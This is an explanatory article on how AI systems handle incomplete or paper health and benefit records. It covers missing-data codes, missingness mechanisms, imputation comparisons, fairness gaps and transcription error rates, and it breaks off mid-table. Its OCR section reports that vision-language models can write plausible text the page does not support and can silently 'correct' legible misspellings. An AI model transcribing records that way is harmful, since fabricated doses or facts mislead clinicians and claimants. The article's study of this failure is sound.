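# How AI systems should behave when records are incomplete or on paper

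## What makes a record incomplete, and what can an AI system do about it?

A record is incomplete when a fact that matters to the decision someone has to make from it is missing or illegible. Clinics, hospitals and benefit offices work from such records every day, and increasingly pass them through AI systems that estimate a risk, turn a scan into text, summarise a history or draft a decision letter. These systems have to handle the gaps in some way, even if they only proceed as though nothing were missing.

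Two invented files show how records can be incomplete. The first is for a 58-year-old woman who comes to a clinic with pneumonia. It holds a list of her medicines, three years of blood tests and a faxed letter from another hospital, but the box for allergies is blank. The clinic's usual treatment is amoxicillin, a penicillin, which can kill a patient with a severe allergy to it. The second is for a man who has claimed a means-tested housing benefit. The claim requires twelve weekly payslips, and his file has ten. He qualifies if he earned nothing in the two missing weeks, because his average income then falls below the limit, but not if he earned his usual wage.

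By a simple count, both files are nearly complete. People who audit health records do often count. Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, describe a Record Strength Score, which divides the number of required items present in a record by the number required:

$$\text{RSS} = \frac{N_{\text{present}}}{N_{\text{required}}}$$

Whether a record is complete enough depends on the decision it is used for. A missing allergy status matters to a clinician deciding whether a patient can have amoxicillin, but would make no difference to someone fitting a brace to her wrist. A completeness score doesn't capture this, because a file with 19 of 20 required items scores 0.95 whether the missing item is the patient's height or her allergy status. The score can still help a hospital find the departments that document badly.

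### How facts go missing

Sometimes nobody wrote the fact down. Perhaps no nurse asked the woman about allergies, or one asked but didn't type in the answer. Even routine measurements go missing this way. Gurupur and colleagues point to Belgian hospitals whose records often lacked height and weight, partly because of the software's default settings.

A fact missing from one record is often written down in another organisation's system. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, measured how complete electronic records were for adults in Florida by linking them to insurance claims. The insurer receives a claim for each visit it pays for, so the claims show visits that the record system missed. The team divided the number of outpatient visits in the record by the number in the claims, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged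 the two ratios. Once a record captured roughly 30% of a patient's visits, it agreed with the linked data closely enough, across 42 diagnoses and medicines, for research use. That threshold is based on group averages, so one patient's record that misses 70% of her visits could still easily omit a penicillin reaction treated elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which key facts were wrong up to 17 times as often for patients with fragmented records as for those with continuous ones.

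A document can also be lost after it is sent. The man may have posted all twelve payslips, and the mailroom may have put two of them in someone else's file. He believes he has complied, so a letter accusing him of failing to supply evidence will be wrong and will baffle him. An illegible entry, by contrast, is still in the file. If the scanner left a grey smear over the pay figure, the original payslip may show what it is.

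The remaining kinds are harder to spot because the field is filled in. An entry can be out of date, like a medicine list from two years ago, and its recorded date may not reveal this. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, the specification for storing allergies in a widely used data format, has a field for the date an entry was first recorded, and notes that the computer often generates this date. A childhood reaction that a clerk copied from a paper chart last week may therefore carry last week's date.

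Entries can also contradict each other. Suppose the faxed letter mentions a rash after penicillin and a later form has "none" under allergies. The HL7 specification lets clinicians mark an allergy as unconfirmed, presumed, confirmed, refuted or entered in error, so someone who resolves the conflict can record the outcome for the next reader. Some software also blocks conflicts at entry. According to Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance*, the documentation for one hospital record system, the service rejects a "no known allergies" code if the patient has an active allergy on file, and cancels the code if someone adds an allergy later. This check covers only coded entries, so it misses an allergy mentioned only in a scanned letter.

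It helps to distinguish these kinds of incompleteness because they need different remedies. The clinic can ask the patient about a fact nobody recorded, or ask the other hospital for a fact recorded there. The office needs a new scan if a payslip is smeared, and a person who can weigh the evidence if two entries conflict.

### Unknown and absent

The woman's blank box means that her allergy status is unknown. If a nurse had asked and written "no known allergies", the file would record an allergy as absent. A careless reader could confuse the two, but only the written entry gives the doctor any reason to think amoxicillin is safe. Similarly, a blank income field in the benefits file means something different from a declared income of zero, and a database that fills blanks with 0 loses that distinction.

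Health data standards distinguish "none known" from "no information". HL7, which publishes the main ones, maintains FHIR, a format for exchanging data between record systems. An earlier version of its rules for patient summaries, in HL7's *Absent and Unknown Data*, had one code for "no information about allergies" and another for "no known allergies", with similar pairs for medicines, devices, vaccinations, health problems and past procedures. The current rules have withdrawn those codes, and HL7's *Empty Sections and Missing Data* now recommends codes from SNOMED CT, a large international vocabulary of clinical terms, with separate entries for "No known allergy" and "No information available". A summary must include the sections on allergies, health problems and medicines, and if one of them has no entries, the system that creates the summary must give a reason.

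HL7's *List Empty Reasons* (2023) gives six reasons why a list in a record may be empty, including "not asked", "withheld" and "unavailable". The most important for AI is "nil known", which requires a clinician to judge, after reasonable investigation, that there is nothing to list. The definition expressly excludes a default that a computer fills in because it has no other information. An AI system that searches a file, finds no allergy and writes "nil known" therefore breaks the rule, even if its search was thorough.

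IHE's *FHIR International Patient Summary* quotes a 2025 international standard that calls for records to state explicitly when a patient is known to have had no vaccinations and when there is no information about vaccinations. The *FHIR New Zealand Patient Summary IG* adds an unreachable source system as a reason for missing data, with a warning that information about the patient may exist but not be included.

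For single missing values, as opposed to empty lists, HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) defines fifteen codes. These are the ones most relevant to a file like the woman's:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | A value should exist, but it is not known | Nobody can say whether she has an allergy |
| not-asked | The workflow never led anyone to find out | Reception skipped the allergy question |
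| asked-unknown | The source did not know when asked | She cannot remember which drug gave her a rash |
| asked-declined | The source refused to answer | She will not discuss her medical history |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known later | The other hospital has promised to send its notes |
| masked | Privacy or security rules block access | Another clinic restricts part of her record |
| not-performed | Nobody carried out the test | She has never had a penicillin skin test |
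| as-text | The content is in the narrative text | The reaction appears only in a letter |
| error | A system or process failed | The transfer broke off halfway |

An AI system can use these codes to decide what to do next. If the code is "not-asked", it is worth asking the patient. If it is "asked-unknown", asking again is probably not worthwhile. If it is "as-text", the system should read the letter. None of the fifteen codes is specifically for an illegible entry or for a value that is present but out of date.

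The codes also depend on people and software using them correctly. In the Oracle system, "no known allergies" has a code, while "not asked" comes back as an empty reply to the query. A program that treats an empty reply as "none" would wrongly conclude that a patient has no known allergies when nobody asked. People can introduce the same error. Medplum's *Representing Allergies*, a software vendor's guide, describes a clinician treating a sprained wrist who doesn't need allergy information and picks "No known allergy" to get past an automatic prompt. A later doctor may take that as a real finding, and no AI system could detect the mistake from the code alone. Who made the entry, and at what kind of visit, would be better clues.

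### How much is still on paper

*Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians had adopted a certified electronic record system by 2024. Many hospitals still use mail or fax to exchange records with other organisations. ASTP/ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, publishes results from a 2025 survey that 2,351 hospitals answered. When a patient moves to another organisation, 40% of these hospitals often send the summary of care by mail or fax, and another 34% sometimes do. For receiving summaries, the figures are 35% and 46%, so about four in five hospitals still get at least some by mail or fax. The share that often sends summaries this way fell from 40% in 2018 to 30% by 2023, then rose back to 40% in 2025. The survey asked how often hospitals use each method,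 not what share of documents they exchange by it, and just over half of the hospitals invited took part.

Records that arrive electronically are not always stored where a system can use them. *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (ASTP/ONC, 2026) reports that 93% of hospitals received summaries electronically in 2025, but only 79% integrated them into their own records. Patel and colleagues report results from a 2024 survey of more than 8,000 family doctors. Among those whose record system cannot help them obtain outside information, 57% said that getting it, for instance by scanning or uploading records, took substantial effort. Even among those satisfied with their system's help, 30% said the same.

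Mental health and addiction services are further behind. ASTP/ONC's *Listening Across Sectors* (2026) summarises a 2024 survey of 21,205 US treatment facilities, in which 25% kept both electronic and paper records and 7% had no electronic system. Nearly a third could not search for records held elsewhere. ASTP/ONC found that 51% of state-run facilities kept both kinds of record, compared with 22% of private for-profit facilities and 3% of federally run ones.

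In poorer countries, paper is often the main record. A review by Gurupur and colleagues puts adoption of electronic records at often 10–40% in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and at more than 50–70% in many rich ones. These rough ranges come from other work, and a clinic with an electronic system may still write most things by hand. Electronic records also have gaps, and the same review puts typical missing rates for key clinical variables at 15–30%.

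### The systems that read these files

A prediction model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and returns a probability, for example that a patient will deteriorate within a day. Many such models need a value for every input, so someone has to decide in advance what to use when one is missing. Filling the gap with an estimated or assumed value is called imputation. The absence of a test result can also be informative, since doctors tend to order tests for patients who look ill. These models are common in US hospitals. Patel and colleagues report that 96% of hospitals with more than 400 beds had implemented AI in 2024, as had 59% of those with fewer than 100. The most widespread use was predicting inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

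Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into text. The software finds the lines on a page, works out the most likely reading of each character or word, and usually attaches a score for how good the match was. It handles clean print well but has much more trouble with handwriting, fax noise, and stamps across columns of figures. Offices often keep the text and discard the scores, so anyone who uses the text later can't tell from it whether a 3 was smeared or clear on the page.

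A vision-language model takes the image itself as input and can answer questions about it, such as what the gross pay on a pay slip is. It uses the rest of the page and patterns from its training to interpret unclear marks. This helps it read bad handwriting, but can also lead the model to fabricate a plausible reading that nothing on the page supports.

Language models work on the text of the file. They can summarise forty pages of notes, pull out the facts that a rule requires, or draft a decision with reasons. If they are connected to an office's software, they can also search another database or write to the claimant. When a record is incomplete, they can therefore write a sensible question about what is missing, which a model that only makes predictions cannot do.

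Offices often chain these systems together, and one kind of gap can turn into another along the way. Suppose the faxed letter about the woman has a handwritten line, "rash with penicillin", which the OCR software cannot read and drops. The language model that summarises the letter finds no mention of an allergy and leaves the allergy field empty. A prescribing tool then treats the empty field as "none". The record of her reaction has gone from illegible to unknown to absent, though no component made an error that its own designers would notice.

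### Four responses, two errors

When the allergy box is blank, a system that advises the doctor could simply answer by recommending amoxicillin. It could answer with a flag, a visible note in its output that the file contains no allergy information. It could ask, by having someone find out from the woman whether she has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic. Or it could hand over the decision to the doctor or a pharmacist, along with what the file does show. Research papers often call this last response "deferring". They use "abstaining" for any case in which the system gives no answer, whether or not it then asks or hands over, but a bare refusal is much less useful to the patient than a good question.

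A system can combine these responses. It might ask whether a patient is allergic to penicillin and meanwhile suggest an antibiotic from another family, since that suggestion does not depend on the answer. The software around a model can also choose the response. For example, if a prediction model can only return a number, the software can check for missing inputs first and send incomplete files to a nurse.

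A system can make two opposite errors. The first is to decide too early, by answering when the missing fact would have changed the answer. For example, it might recommend amoxicillin to a patient whose allergy isn't in the record. If a benefits record is missing two weeks of a man's earnings, a system may pay him when he doesn't qualify because it assumes he earned nothing, or refuse him when he does qualify because it assumes he earned his usual wage.

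The opposite error is to withhold a decision needlessly. A system that handed over every file would never decide too early, but it would be useless. Suppose the man's ten payslips were so low that two more weeks at his usual wage would still leave him under the limit. Demanding the missing slips would delay money he is owed either way, and he may lose it altogether if he cannot find them. This error is easier to overlook because people rarely count a delayed case as a wrong decision.

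Which of the two errors is worse depends on the case, even when the same information is missing. If the woman is awake in the consulting room, asking her about penicillin takes half a minute, so there is no excuse for guessing. If she arrives unconscious with the infection in her blood, there may be nobody to ask, and HL7's reason code for the empty list would be "unavailable". Waiting an hour for the other hospital's records could then do her more harm than carefully choosing a drug without them.

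## What does a prediction model make of missing data, and whom does that harm?

Most prediction models return a number even for a patient whose file is half empty. Whether that does harm depends largely on why the entries are missing and how the developers handled the gaps.

### Why entries are missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. They differ in what the chance of a gap depends on.

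An entry is missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is unrelated to the patient. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a measurement that staff skip because the equipment has failed.

An entry is "missing at random" if the chance that it is missing depends only on facts the record shows. The name is misleading because such gaps can follow a strong pattern. For example, intensive care staff may record the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for how conscious a patient is, more often than staff on other wards. If the record names the ward, and nothing else about the patient affects whether staff record the score, the missing scores are missing at random.

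An entry is "missing not at random" if the chance that it is missing depends on its value, even among patients whose records otherwise look the same. For example, a patient may decline to rate his pain because it is so severe. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician who expects a patient's lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe infection, to be normal and so doesn't measure it.

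In symbols, let $R$ be the pattern of which entries are present, $X_{\text{obs}}$ the values in the record and $X_{\text{mis}}$ the values missing from it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Completely at random:}\quad & P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(R)\\
\text{At random:}\quad & P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})\\
\text{Not at random:}\quad & P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) \text{ still depends on } X_{\text{mis}}
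\end{aligned}
$$

A hospital usually can't tell from its data alone whether entries are missing at random, because the values that would settle the question are the missing ones. It has to find out how staff decide what to measure. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) argues that health data are essentially never missing at random. In one of its examples, night staff let a patient sleep through a blood sugar check because waking him would mean finding an interpreter, a reason few databases have a place to record.

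### What a test order reveals

For prediction, it also matters whether missingness is "informative", meaning related to the outcome, as it is when doctors test mainly the patients they are worried about.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, measured how strong this effect is. They took all 669,452 eligible patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in one year and checked whether the records showed each patient as alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they first looked only at whether the patient had had the test, not at the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was associated with survival for 233 of them. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included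 cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore be associated with either a higher or a lower risk of death.

For the 210 tests where it was possible, the team then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 36 tests, neither the result nor the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of the remaining 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

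White blood cell counts, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, illustrate why. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for people who seem well, and 85.4% of patients with a normal count at that hour survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so their result does not mean that timing would predict better than a full set of results. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, come closer to testing that by predicting which of 23,426 intensive care patients would die within the next 12 hours. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. An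 AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model given only how often staff had taken each measurement, and for how many hours they had not, scored 0.76. A model given the measured values scored 0.85, and one given both scored 0.86. How often staff measure is therefore a good predictor by itself, but it added little here once the model had the values.

### Ways of handling the gaps

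Developers have several options, and each relies on an assumption about why entries are missing.

| Method | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | Patients with gaps resemble patients without them | The model learns mainly from sick patients, and has no answer for a new patient with a gap |
| Assume the value is normal | Staff skip a test only when the result would be normal | A sick patient whom nobody tested looks healthy |
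| Fill in the average | The missing value is close to the average | Every patient gets the same value, whatever the rest of the file shows |
| Carry the last value forward | Nothing has changed since the last measurement | The model misses a recent deterioration, and a patient with no earlier value still has a gap |
| Estimate from the other entries | The rest of the record accounts for the gap | The estimate is off if the reason for the gap is not in the record |
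| Add a missing-value indicator | Staff leave entries blank for the same reasons wherever the model is used | The indicator misleads when practice changes |
| Use a model that accepts gaps | Gaps mean the same in use as they did in training | The model can absorb local habits without an explicit indicator that a reviewer could inspect |

Dropping incomplete records is the most common way to handle missing data in clinical prediction research, according to Digitale and colleagues. It skews the sample towards the sick, because healthy patients tend to have fewer test results and so are more likely to be dropped. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had been given anaesthetics and graded by anaesthetists for general health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as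 healthy patients in class 1.

It is also common to assume that a missing result is normal. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, say that this probably introduces bias. The assumption is reasonable when a competent doctor has examined the patient and seen no need for the test, but dangerous when the doctor has missed something. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023), a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, points out that an early warning algorithm could indicate "low risk" simply because nobody ordered the tests. A doctor who had missed the sepsis would then see a reassuring result when she needed a warning.

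Methods for imputing a missing value from the other entries range from a single regression to multiple imputation. In multiple imputation, software draws several plausible values for each gap, makes a prediction from each completed copy of the data and averages the predictions. Statisticians developed the method mainly to estimate effects without overstating their certainty, so they usually include the outcome when filling gaps. A hospital can't do this for a new patient because nobody knows the outcome yet.

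A missing-value indicator is an extra yes/no input that marks whether an entry is missing, while a fixed value fills the gap. Some models, including many built from decision trees, don't need the gaps filled. They send missing values down whichever branch reduced the error most during training.

### Simple methods against elaborate ones

Two comparisons from 2025 suggest that elaborate imputation often gains little. Gao and colleagues predicted bloodstream infections from central lines, the catheters that staff place in large veins. They used 30,862 catheter episodes from 2012 and 2013 at the university hospitals in Leuven, Belgium, of which 970 led to an infection. Each day the model estimated the risk over the next seven days, and the team repeated the comparison over 100 random splits of the data. These were the highest average AUCs:

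| Method | Highest average AUC |
|---|---|
| Missing-value indicators | 0.782 |
| Median or most common value | 0.776 |
| Regression imputation | 0.768 |
| Indicators combined with an imputation model that uses past measurements | 0.783 |

Missing-value indicators performed better than every imputation method used alone, and combining indicators with imputation added almost nothing. Filling gaps with the median came second, ahead of methods that took far more computing. The differences are small, so a hospital might reasonably choose among these methods on other grounds, such as how they perform when clinical practice changes.

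Digitale and colleagues studied 886 children on ventilators in a San Francisco intensive care unit. To measure how close each imputed value came to the truth, they first filled every gap to make a complete dataset, then deleted about 10%, 18% or 36% of the entries. They simulated five mechanisms for the deletions, including three strengths of missing not at random. They repeated each combination of mechanism and percentage 20 times, which gave 300 datasets for each of two outcomes: whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully, and the child's blood pressure four hours later.

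Carrying the last value forward gave the most accurate imputed values in every scenario, and generally the best predictions. Its predictions were only 1.28% better on average, and multiple imputation with random forests, which combine many decision trees, did better on AUC when fewer entries were missing. Filling in the average gave the least accurate imputed values, yet one type of model predicted the ventilator outcome almost as well with it as with the best method. The amount of missing data mattered more than the mechanism that caused it to be missing.

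The design may have favoured carrying values forward, since the team had filled many of the original gaps from neighbouring measurements. When they checked this using only values that staff had recorded, the method was still among the best. The setting also helps, because intensive care nurses assess a child at least every four hours. The last value is therefore usually recent, while in general practice it might be two years old.

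*Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, which used children's records, reports a similar result. Two simple methods filled in missing race about as well as a random forest or better, though the random forest was among the best methods for ethnicity.

Neither 2025 comparison tested what happens when measurement practices differ from those in a model's training data. The Leuven team trained and tested on patients from one hospital over the same two years. The San Francisco team tested on later patients but deleted values by the same rules throughout.

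### A model moves to a clinic without a laboratory

In an invented example of the danger, a hospital sees 1,000 patients with the same complaint. Its doctors order a blood test for the 200 who look most ill, and 40 of those die. Of the 800 they don't test, 16 die. A model trained on these records predicts a 2% risk of death for an untested patient, which is correct at this hospital.

A rural clinic then adopts the model. The clinic sees 1,000 similar patients but has no laboratory, so none of them is tested, and 56 die. The model still gives each of them a 2% risk, so it predicts 20 deaths.

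The overall risk is the same in both places:

$$
P(\text{death}) = \underbrace{0.2 \times 0.20}_{\text{tested}} + \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.02}_{\text{untested}} = 0.056
$$

Patients at the hospital went untested only if a doctor had looked at them and was not worried. The clinic has no laboratory, so nobody there is tested, and an untested patient's risk is the overall risk, 5.6%.

Most of the error falls on the patients at highest risk, which the average doesn't show. The hospital's doctors would have tested about 200 of the clinic's patients. The true risk for these patients is 20%, but the model predicts 2%. If the clinic transfers patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, it will transfer nobody. At the hospital, the same threshold would have picked out the 200 tested patients, including 40 of the 56 who died.

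The example also assumes that testing does not affect who dies. If test results lead to treatment that saves lives, more than 56 of the clinic's patients will die, and the prediction will be further off.

Filling in the average test result may not solve the problem. When 800 patients all have exactly the same filled-in value, a flexible model can use that value to distinguish them from other patients and learn the same 2%. Digitale and colleagues suggest that this kind of pattern may explain why filling in the average worked so well in some of their models.

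The developers could instead leave the test out of the model, which would then give every patient a risk of 5.6%. That is right on average at the clinic, but staff couldn't use it to decide whom to transfer. At the hospital, this model would be worse than the original because it would give tested patients a risk of 5.6% when their actual risk is 20%. The hospital therefore has good reason to use a model that relies on the information in its doctors' test orders, even though the clinic has good reason to refuse that model.

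### Do some groups have more gaps?

The same error can arise inside one hospital if its doctors test one group less than another at the same level of illness. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill. Doctors test the 200 sickest patients in group A but only half of the 200 sickest in group B, chosen without regard to risk. Again assume that testing doesn't affect who dies. The untested patients in group A have a 2% risk, as before. In group B, 36 of the 900 untested patients die, which is 4%. A model trained on both groups together learns a risk of about 3.1% for any untested patient, which is too high for group A and too low for group B.

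Whether this happens in practice depends on how unequal testing is. Pradhan and colleagues studied lactate measurement among 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis. After adjusting for illness and other factors, they found little variation by race, sex or command of English, though they had expected some. Black patients had slightly higher odds of a test on the first day than white patients (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). Asian and Hispanic patients did not differ clearly from white patients, nor did patients with limited English from proficient speakers. Among patients who had a first test, women were then measured about 6% less often than men, and privately insured patients about 7% more often than others. By far the largest of these differences was for planned admissions, whose patients had 70% more measurements.

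Other measurements show different patterns. Shi and colleagues estimated that, in the first 24 hours of intensive care, staff recorded blood pressure 34.2 times for white patients, 32.8 times for Black patients and 32.4 times for Hispanic patients, after adjustment for severity. Age made more difference for some measurements, such as temperature, with 12.2 readings for patients over 65 and 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. El Mir and colleagues cite an analysis in which Black patients had 6% more blood sugar checks than white patients, Hispanic patients had 11% more than white patients, and English speakers had 8% more than other patients.

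These differences are mostly small, and they don't consistently disadvantage one group. But all three analyses used databases from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, where intensive care staff measure everyone often, so they provide little evidence about clinics where a test costs the patient a day's wages. Another weakness is that they adjust for illness using severity scores, which depend partly on laboratory results. If staff test a group too little, its patients may look healthier than they are.

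### An experiment in emergency triage

In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested whether filling gaps in patient records would help one racial group more than another. They used a model based on a tool that recommends how urgently emergency department staff should see each patient. One of its inputs is the problem list, where clinicians enter a patient's medical conditions. The data code a condition as 0 both when the patient does not have it and when nobody has recorded it, so the model treats unrecorded conditions as absent.

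The team took 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and made predictions for each test patient twice. One prediction used the problem list as it stood at triage, and the other used the fuller list from the end of the visit. The fuller list raised the AUC by between 0.027 and 0.058, depending on the outcome and the group, and the gain did not differ significantly between Black and white patients. The errors in predicting hospital admission, at the threshold the team chose, changed as follows:

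| | Black patients | Non-Hispanic white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients whom the model missed, list at triage | 42% | 39% |
| Admitted patients whom the model missed, fuller list | 27% | 23% |
| Other patients whom the model wrongly marked, list at triage | 20% | 26% |
| Other patients whom the model wrongly marked, fuller list | 23% | 32% |

The fuller list helped the model find many more of the patients who needed admission, but it also produced more false alarms. Where the two groups did differ significantly, the fuller list changed the predictions more for white patients. The experiment supports the conclusion that missing medical history made the predictions worse for both groups. It does not support the conclusion that racial disparities in missing data worsened predictions for the affected groups, although a later review, *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and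 cannabis use disorders screening and management* (Frimpong and Hlormenu, 2026), cites it as evidence for that.

Even that effect may be smaller than it appears. Some conditions arose during the visit, though the team found similar results when they left two likely ones, sepsis and acute kidney injury, unchanged. Hospitals also tend to record more diagnoses for patients they admit, so the fuller list may partly reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict.

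The experiment could also have missed a real disparity, because it filled only the gaps that staff filled during the visit. At triage, about 36% of visits in both groups had an empty problem list. By the end of the visit, the share was 20% for white patients and 24% for Black patients. Black patients were more likely to leave before anyone saw them (15.1% against 12.6%) and to go home directly from the emergency department. Any conditions that nobody recorded were missing from both versions of the data.

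### Gaps that do not show as blanks

Some people are missing from the data entirely. El Mir and colleagues report that Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to leave intensive care against medical advice. Patients who leave this way have nearly 50% higher mortality over eight years, and the hospital can't record their illness after they go. A model trained on patients who stayed will tend to underestimate the risk for people like those who left. Imputation can't fix this because it fills gaps in existing rows, and these people have no row in the table.

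A diagnosis that nobody made is similarly hard to see. Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, used the general practice records of 112,872 people in the Netherlands to predict who would go into hospital the following year. The researchers describe the database as having no missing values. By the usual measures of fairness, the predictions slightly favoured patients with a non-Western migration background. But when the researchers examined each diagnosis separately, they found that cancer had a stronger effect on the predictions for these patients than for Dutch patients. They suggest that this may reflect inequalities in cancer diagnosis and care. Doctors may diagnose cancer later in this group, so that a recorded cancer tends to be more serious. The study can't confirm this, but a database with no missing values can still lack diagnoses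 that should have been made.

Missing data can also weaken checks for unfairness. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit of a model that predicts hospital and emergency visits. Patients whose race was unknown had 17% of their data missing, while most inputs had less than 5% missing overall. Two measures of neighbourhood disadvantage were missing more often than other inputs because some patients had no address on file. An audit that compares only patients of known race would leave out the patients with the most missing data.

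### When is missingness a useful signal?

Agniel and colleagues object to treating these patterns as noise. A blood test at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and her impression of the patient, which often appear nowhere else in the record, so ignoring it discards information that might save a life.

This is a good argument for a model that stays where its developers trained it, though the gains in the studies above were modest. The invented clinic example suggests how large the loss could be after a move, but none of these studies measured that loss on real patients.

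The signal remains predictive at a new site if staff there decide whom to test in much the same way. This may be true of two large hospitals with similar laboratories and guidelines. But Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on their timing data might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

Practice can also change while the model stays in the same hospital. Gao and colleagues found that after 2017, Leuven's doctors rarely ordered tests for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The model had used the absence of a ciclosporin result as an input, and now nearly every patient lacked one. They also imagine a hospital that starts to require nurses to tick a box for each routine check. A blank that might once have meant the nurse had found nothing wrong might now mean that she was too busy to tick the box. The model can also cause such a change if its predictions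 lead doctors to order different tests.

The value of a prediction also depends on who uses it. A manager estimating how many beds the hospital will need next week can benefit from a prediction that reflects the doctors' suspicions, because he doesn't already know them. A doctor deciding whether to test a patient already knows whether she is worried. If a model rates the patient as low risk because the doctor has not ordered a test, the rating only reflects her own opinion.

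A hospital that wants to adopt a model from elsewhere can compare how often each input is missing at the two sites, but this check is weak. In the example, the share of untested patients rises only from 80% to 100%, while an untested patient's risk of death nearly triples. Comparing actual deaths with predicted deaths is more reliable, because 56 deaths against a predicted 20 would be hard to overlook. A small clinic would struggle to do this, since among 50 patients the model would predict one death and the clinic should expect about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have to ask the developers why patients went untested at the original hospital and compare those reasons with its own.

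Developers can reduce the problem by choosing inputs that staff collect for almost everyone. The sepsis study *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* did this for one of its algorithms, which used only data available at triage for nearly every patient. Recording more precisely why an entry is missing would also help. The standard code "not-performed" covers both a test that a doctor thought unnecessary and one that the clinic could not carry out, and in the example those cases carry risks of 2% and 5.6%.

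## What goes wrong when paper or speech is turned into text?

A prediction model works on values that someone has already entered. When the values are in a faxed letter or on a scanned payslip, software has to read them first. The software can miss a fact, which leaves a gap, or add one that isn't on the page, which is harder to notice because the field is filled in.

### How software reads a page

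Traditional OCR makes little use of the surrounding words, so when a mark is unclear it tends to output a lookalike, such as 1 for I or "rn" for "m". The result is often visibly wrong. A nurse who sees "penicii1in" knows the software has misread something, and can usually tell what the word was.

A vision-language model writes the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It chooses each token using a probability that depends on both the image and the text it has already written:

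$$P(t_k \mid \text{image},\ t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

A model that transcribes a page can calculate a most probable next word even where the image shows nothing legible, and it doesn't have to match each word it writes to a mark on the page. If a smudge follows "take one tablet twice", for example, the model may write "daily" because that is probably the next word. Its errors can therefore be correctly spelled words that make sense in context, and a nurse has no reason to question them.

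Some developers train smaller vision-language models specifically for transcription. These also generate text token by token, and some of them share the weakness.

### What an error rate measures

Researchers usually score transcriptions by character error rate (CER). They count the smallest number of changes that would turn the correct text into the software's output, and divide by the length of the correct text:

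$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of characters replaced, $D$ the number left out, $I$ the number added, and $N$ the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words. Either rate can exceed 100%, because software can add any amount of text. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CER of about 254% on poor scans of Spanish history texts for one set-up built around a small vision-language model.

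Both rates treat all errors as equally serious. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software reading a dose of 50 as 500. Suppose the prescription has 600 characters in 100 words. The extra zero could cause a harmful tenfold overdose, but it is only one added character, so the CER is 0.17% (1/600) and the WER is 1%. A system that read the dose correctly but got ten characters wrong in the clinic's address would have a CER of 1.7%, ten times as high, although its errors would be unlikely to hurt anyone.

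Small error rates also add up over a form. If software reads each field correctly 98% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance of at least one wrong field on a form with 30 fields is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

An office would therefore have a wrong value on nearly half its forms. Which fields are wrong matters more to it than the average.

### Silent corrections

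If a page contains a misspelling, a faithful transcription contains it too. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software keeps such errors or quietly corrects them. The researchers built a benchmark called FaithC4 from 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page by shuffling the letters inside a word, swapping letters for lookalikes, or replacing a word's letters at random, then rendered the text as clean print. Every character was legible, so a system that restored the original word was overriding what the image showed.

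The team ran 15 systems and sorted their errors on the altered words. The table shows some results for English pages with shuffled letters. The last column multiplies the share of altered words that a system got wrong by the share of those errors that restored the original word.

| System | Type | Rise in WER (percentage points) | Share of errors that restored the original word | Share of all altered words restored (approx.) |
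|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
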